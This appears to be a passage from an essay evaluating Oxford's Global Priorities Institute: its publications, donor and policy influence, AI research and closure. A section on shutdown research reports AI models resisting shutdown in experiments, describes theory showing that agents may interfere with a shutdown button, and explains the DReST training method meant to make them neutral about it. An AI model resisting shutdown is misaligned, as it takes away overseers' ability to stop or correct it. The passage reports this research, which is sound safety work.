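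The third step is the weakest. People may be willing to pay for safety, but they may not do so unless someone makes them, because everyone benefits from preventing a global catastrophe whether or not they contributed. GPI's economists made the same point in their agenda, where they expected both markets and governments to provide far too little protection. So growth may help make the long future in Greaves and MacAskill's estimates possible, but it doesn't guarantee it.

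### Who wrote the economics papers?

GPI cannot count this result as the work of its staff, because its final publication list marks Trammell as an affiliate and Aschenbrenner as neither staff nor affiliate. It also cannot count the list's most prestigious economics papers as staff work.

Economists usually rank five journals above the rest: the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Review of Economic Studies*. Four papers on GPI's list appeared in them, three by affiliates and one by an outside author. Papers by GPI staff appeared in respected general and specialist journals ranked just below these.

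| Author | Status on GPI's list | Journal | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millner | Affiliate | *American Economic Review* | 2020 |
| Jones | Affiliate | *American Economic Review* | 2022 |
| Eden | Affiliate | *Econometrica* | 2023 |
| Harstad | Outside author | *Journal of Political Economy* | 2023 |
| Vivalt | Staff | *Journal of the European Economic Association* | 2020 |
| Vivalt and Coville | Staff (Vivalt) | *Journal of Development Economics* | 2023 |
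| Bell and Toma | Staff (Toma) | *Journal of Public Economics* | 2024 |
| Vivalt, Coville and KC | Staff (Vivalt) | *Journal of Development Economics* | 2025 |

The affiliates' papers are weak evidence of what GPI added, because affiliates had jobs elsewhere and might well have written the same papers without it. Millner's paper on discounting appeared in the same year that GPI's first two full-time postdoctoral economists arrived. GPI may have suggested topics or improved drafts, but one would have to ask the affiliates to find out. Sempere's post warned that when an organisation has many affiliates, it is hard to tell how many people really work for it and how much those people produce for the money.

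The staff marks also make GPI look better than they should. Eva Vivalt became its second director around the start of 2023, so she had already finished her 2020 paper when she took the job. Tarsney has been an affiliate since 2022, according to his CV, but the list still marks him as staff on papers from 2024 and 2025.

Timing explains some of the gap, because economics papers can take years to reach a top journal and GPI closed less than five years after those first postdocs arrived. Several staff papers were still working papers at that point. But GPI's philosophers did much better. Counted just as generously, they had ten papers in four leading journals: five in *Noûs*, two each in *Ethics* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and one in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*.

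### Recruiting and training economists

In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt wrote that GPI's economists had worked mostly on theory, and that she wanted more careful empirical research and a larger network outside Oxford. GPI already had some people from other universities. Julian Jamison was on leave from Exeter, Mattie Toma was visiting from Warwick, and Vivalt herself was on leave from Toronto.

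One working paper shows what empirical research could add. David Rhys Bernard of Rethink Priorities, with Jojo Lee and Victor Yaneng Wang of GPI, tested a method for estimating a policy's long-run effects from early results. They applied it to nine long-running randomised trials in development economics and compared the estimates with what happened. These trials cover years or decades, much shorter than the timescales of longtermism, but they let researchers check long-range predictions against outcomes.

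GPI did well at attracting economists at the start of their careers. Its predoctoral programme employed them in research posts before they began a doctorate, and GPI listed 14 alumni placements: two each at Chicago and the London School of Economics, and one each at Berkeley, Stanford, Northwestern, Georgetown, Columbia, MIT, MIT Sloan, Oxford, Toulouse and Zurich. This is the best evidence that GPI could attract promising economists, though the list doesn't show how many people took part or what they went on to study. They might also have won these places after a research job elsewhere.

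In December 2024 Vivalt described economics and psychology at GPI as just "stubs", with researchers elsewhere doing most of the work that GPI supported, mainly through ideas, workshops and discussion. Her reasons for this approach were that universities rarely hire many people in one small field, because they want a range of specialists, and that GPI's junior researchers would eventually take jobs elsewhere anyway. She saw it as a sign of the field's maturity that most of its research now happened at other institutions.

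That conclusion needs more evidence. Having researchers in many places could mean that the field has matured, or that economists were already studying the topic before GPI existed. Evidence that economists changed what they worked on because of GPI would help distinguish the two. The strategy Vivalt describes is still reasonable for a small institute, and it means that counting staff papers captures less of what GPI was trying to do by then.

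### The research agendas of 2024

Vivalt made these remarks in a discussion of GPI's last research agendas. In November 2024 the Global Priorities Institute (2024) replaced its joint agenda for philosophy and economics with separate agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology. Vivalt said the new agendas' main purpose was to guide researchers outside GPI.

Longtermism no longer dominated the institute's research agendas. The philosophy agenda had one part on the long-term future and others on minds and moral status, artificial intelligence, and general problems of prioritisation. The economics agenda covered general methods, such as forecasting and measuring cost-effectiveness, and particular topics, such as catastrophes, population and AI. The Global Priorities Institute's *Psychology and Behavioral Science Research Agenda* (2024) listed nine areas, from moral values to decision-making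 in institutions.

The commenter jackva objected to the psychologists' claim that critical decisions about AI, pandemics and nuclear war depend on human psychology. He thought institutions, politics and culture explain most of the differences in outcomes. He would have expected a programme on such decisions to recruit historians and political scientists too, with psychology and behavioural science making up perhaps 5–20% of the effort.

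Lucius Caviola, who led much of GPI's psychology research, replied that social psychology already takes these settings into account, and that people's values and beliefs shape how they act within institutions. He cited his work on whether people risk their reputations by warning about a danger to society. He defended the research, which jackva also admired, but did not answer the point about proportion. GPI had set out to find the most important questions, but it chose psychology as the next discipline to add without showing why it mattered more than political science or history.

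Ozzie Gooen, QURI's founder, thought that the psychologists and economists working on forecasting focused too much on improving human judgement. He argued that training people is slow and expensive, while AI systems were improving quickly and were easier to study. He wanted more research on making AI systems' reasoning reliable. GPI's economists had included one such question in their agenda, on how to design incentives so that AI systems tell the truth, but it was a small part. Vivalt thought Gooen's idea might have merit and asked him for details.

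## Did GPI change what anyone did, and why did it close?

GPI's research had at least one documented effect on donors, because it helped inspire a charitable fund that held about $3.2 million in November 2026. The evidence that the research influenced policy or AI companies is much weaker. GPI closed at the end of July 2025 without giving a public reason.

### Donors

Sempere guessed in June 2021 that Philip Trammell's work on patient philanthropy might lead to a fund, and it did. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that encourages entrepreneurs to donate part of their profits, launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund later that year. The fund's web page, *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, credits Trammell's research on the timing of giving with inspiring Founders Pledge's own research into patient strategies. But the guess was safer than it looks, because Founders Pledge had spent nearly two years preparing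 the fund, according to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, and was well into that work when Sempere wrote.

The fund invests donations and waits for an exceptional opportunity to protect future generations, which may take years, decades or even centuries to appear. Its appeal is compound growth. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $1 million becomes about $130 million in a century. But waiting is a mistake if the best opportunities disappear faster than the money grows, which could happen if most of the danger to humanity falls in the next few decades.

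The fund started with $1 million from its founding supporters and had $3,249,320 invested by November 2026. Founders Pledge makes one small grant a year from it to stay in practice. It has granted $2,000 in 2023, $2,600 in 2024 and $5,393 in 2025, a total of about 0.3% of the fund. The last grant went to METR, which measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing. At the launch, Founders Pledge planned to make the fund independent once it reached $100 million, or after ten years if it held at least $10 million. To reach $10 million by the end of 2031, the fund would have to grow by about 25% a year, including new donations.

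Trammell's research affected how some people gave, but nobody can yet tell whether this did more good. Some of them might otherwise have given the same money to charities that would have spent it at once. The fund is also weaker evidence that GPI could persuade people outside its own circle, because its five-person management committee includes Trammell, Eva Vivalt and Luke Ding, one of the donors who paid for GPI's launch.

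Sempere had mainly hoped for changes at much larger foundations, such as Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's pages on its grants to GPI describe the institute's work as foundational research on prioritising causes, but they don't name any decision that the research changed. The grants show that a large donor thought such research worth funding, but not that it acted on the results.

### Policy

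GPI staff, including first author Saad, contributed to a 2024 submission on the UN's interim report on governing AI. This shows that GPI tried to influence policy. To show that it succeeded, someone would have to find a change in the UN's later work that matches a request in the submission, and check whether other people had made the same request.

There are clearer signs that politicians paid attention to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom founded to study humanity's long-term prospects. Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom briefed a UN committee in 2015 and that several staff presented their work to the British parliament. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted FHI's Toby Ord in a speech to the UN General Assembly in 2021. This closely matches the prestige pathway Sempere described, in which politicians listen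 to an Oxford academic. Politicians can listen without changing policy, but Ough also credits FHI with helping to shape governments' biosecurity policies.

### Universities

GPI held 20 academic workshops and two memorial lecture series, one in philosophy named after Derek Parfit and one in economics named after Tony Atkinson. It also ran a summer fellowship that introduced many early-career researchers to the field. The number of workshops doesn't show how many careers they changed, if any.

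GPI did not run the fellowship in 2024. Vivalt explained in the discussion of Global Priorities Institute's new agendas that the top few participants brought much higher "returns" than the average one, and that the programme took an enormous amount of researchers' time, all at one point in the year. Since doctoral students are around for several years, she argued, GPI could run it less often, choose more strictly and still catch most of the best people. If she was right, counting fellows would be a poor way to measure GPI's influence, and it would be better to follow the strongest few.

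One commenter, lilly, thought the agendas would help graduate students elsewhere who wanted useful dissertation topics, and called GPI "in many ways, the academic cornerstone of EA". A count of dissertations that began this way would be better evidence.

### The turn to AI

Safer AI was the one pathway Sempere had set aside, but GPI soon took it up. GPI's final publication list has 34 works under headings about AI or digital minds (AI systems that might be conscious), none dated before 2022. According to Vivalt, GPI hired a few researchers in AI, who then helped write the 2024 agenda.

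Elliott Thornley's work on shutdown is the clearest example of GPI's philosophers trying to solve an engineering problem. In *The Shutdown Problem*, which first appeared in GPI's working paper series, Thornley asked how to design an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

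Suppose an agent expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it keeps running and 4 if someone shuts it down, and the chance of shutdown is 50%. Its expected total is 7. If it can give up 1 unit to cut the chance of shutdown to 10%, its expected total rises to 8.4 after subtracting that unit, so it does better by making the trade. If it instead expected 4 units from running and 10 from being shut down, it would give up a unit to get itself shut down.

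Making the agent indifferent to when it shuts down would not solve this. Suppose it is indifferent between a certain short run and every possible long run, good or bad. If its preferences are consistent, it must also be indifferent between the good long runs and the bad ones, so it has no reason to do its job well.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposed an agent that has no preference between runs of different lengths. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible run of the agent. Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Someone with no preference between a career in law and one in music may still have none if the lawyer's salary rises by £100, whereas someone exactly indifferent would then choose law. Similarly, a POST agent can prefer a good long run to a bad long run without ranking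 either against a short one. Thornley proved that POST, together with some other conditions, makes an agent neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to make one length of run more likely than another.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Thornley's colleague Adam Bales had refuted an argument that any advanced AI would fill in such gaps in its preferences to stop other agents exploiting it. The argument holds that an agent can avoid exploitation only by acting as if it maximised expected utility. Refuting it doesn't prove that POST agents are safe from exploitation, but it removes a general reason for thinking they could not be.

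### Training the agents

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method based on the theory, called DReST. The method reduces an agent's reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length, so the agent does best by choosing lengths at random and performing well at each one. Simple agents trained this way in small grid worlds learned to do both.

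Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the test to more complex agents. In their grid worlds, an agent collects coins and can press a button to postpone the end of the game. They scored neutrality by how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available lengths. With two lengths, a 50–50 split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. They scored usefulness as

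$$\sum_{l}\Pr(L=l\mid\pi)\,\frac{E_{\pi}(C\mid L=l)}{E_{\pi^*_l}(C\mid L=l)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's way of playing, $L$ is the length of the game, $C$ is the number of coins, and $\pi^*_l$ is the best way of playing a game of length $l$. The fraction compares the agent's coins with the most it could expect in a game of that length, and the sum averages this over the lengths it chooses.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues also tested two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in situations unlike their training, where the models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

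| Result | Model | Without DReST | With DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | Qwen | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| | Llama | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | Qwen | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| | Llama | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The trained models usually didn't try to influence shutdown, but between a fifth and a third of the time they gave something up to do so, which a neutral agent would never do. The method clearly made both models more neutral in a test they had not trained for, but it is far from guaranteeing neutrality.

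### Is the method worth its cost?

David Thorstad, a former colleague of Thornley's at GPI, doubts that the problem is as serious as it seems. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he points out that the theorem about the button concerns an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A request gives the agent new information, because people may be making it to avert a catastrophe. If the agent cares about people or their wishes, it may then prefer to stop. Anyone who predicts that it would resist anyway has to assume that it badly misunderstands human preferences or largely doesn't care about them, even when people state them emphatically.

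This weakens the theorem as a reason to expect a catastrophe. It matters less to someone designing a safeguard, since a safeguard is most useful if training has failed to make the agent care.

Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems and then warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Clear instructions may therefore achieve much of what DReST is meant to do for some models, without retraining.

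Thorstad also objects that neutral agents perform worse. Suppose an agent can collect one coin before the game ends, or postpone the end and collect two. An ordinary agent postpones the end and gets two coins. A neutral agent does so only half the time, so it averages 1.5. Both still get the maximum score for usefulness, because each collects as many coins as possible in the time it has. If postponing brought 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues knew that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness in this way.

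The objection is correct, but the size of the loss depends on how much control the agent has. If people decide how long it runs and it cannot affect their decision, neutrality loses nothing. The loss is greatest when the agent can extend its own run and would do a lot of good with the extra time. A developer would have to decide whether to give up that good for an agent with less reason to resist shutdown.

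Other researchers have noticed the proposal. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on a method for testing how AI agents respond to shutdown, cites three of Thornley's papers. But citing a proposal is much easier than training a commercial model with it. The people who ran the 2026 experiment worked at universities or independently and used models that anyone can download.

### AI welfare

GPI's researchers also studied whether AI systems could be conscious and how people should treat them if so. Their arguments did not all support the same view. Andreas Mogensen challenged what may be the strongest argument that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of. If it does, a computer might not be conscious however well it imitates a brain. Lucius Caviola and other psychologists studied what the public and AI researchers believe about AI consciousness.

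The work most relevant to AI companies was probably *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). GPI's list marks only one of the paper's ten authors, Butlin, as GPI staff, so GPI could claim only a share of the credit for anything a company did because of it. The shutdown research is easier to trace to GPI, because Thornley developed the proposal while working there.

### Funding and closure

Open Philanthropy continued to support GPI after Sempere's evaluation. After a grant in August 2022, it recommended £2,065,000 (about $2.5 million) for operating costs in February 2023. It later recommended two more grants for the same purpose, totalling £2,395,000 (about $3.1 million).

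In November 2024, lilly asked how GPI could afford the broader agendas it had just published. By lilly's reading of Open Philanthropy's website, GPI had received about $3 million roughly every six months between August 2022 and October 2023, and nothing since. There had been no fellowship that year, and lilly had the impression that GPI had stopped hiring postdoctoral researchers.

Vivalt agreed that funding was tighter than before but called this picture misleading. She said that GPI had other funders, that grants could pay for activities many years ahead, and that the dates on the website did not match when GPI had applied for or received the money. She did not say whether hiring was on hold. Lilly apologised and corrected the comment. In her reply, Vivalt also announced that she had resigned as director for personal reasons and that Bales would become acting director.

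GPI closed eight months later. It gave no reason on its website, and no explanation from its staff, its funders or Oxford has come to light. A shortage of money or difficulty finding a new director would fit this sequence of events, but there is no direct evidence for either. Vivalt's remarks are evidence against a sudden funding crisis in late 2024, though they don't rule out one in the following months.

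FHI's closure in April 2024 may not explain GPI's, even though both institutes belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, because FHI had been in open difficulty with the faculty for years. Ough reports that the university stopped FHI from hiring in late 2020 and froze its fundraising. According to Bostrom, the university said it was closing FHI because it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. A former FHI employee wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that GPI, in the same department and offices, did not seem to have the same problems and could still hire.

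Ough also noted that GPI had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, and described it as "less zany than FHI and more academically legible". One of FHI's former assistant directors told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". GPI's philosophers did publish in those journals, which may be why they got on better with the faculty than FHI did. But Ough and the former employee were both describing GPI while it was still open, so their accounts can't show that relations stayed good until it closed.

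### Where the people and projects went

Thornley moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and continued the shutdown research, including the 2026 experiment with Carissa Cullen of Oxford. Founders Pledge lists Vivalt as an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. She and Trammell remain on the Patient Philanthropy Fund's committee.

William MacAskill lists Forethought first among his organisations in *Nonprofits*. Forethought studies how the world should handle the arrival of AI systems that surpass human abilities, a narrower subject than GPI's. When GPI closed, it named no successor but expected a community of interested researchers to continue much of its work. It also offered a mailing list for news of any future project with the same mission.
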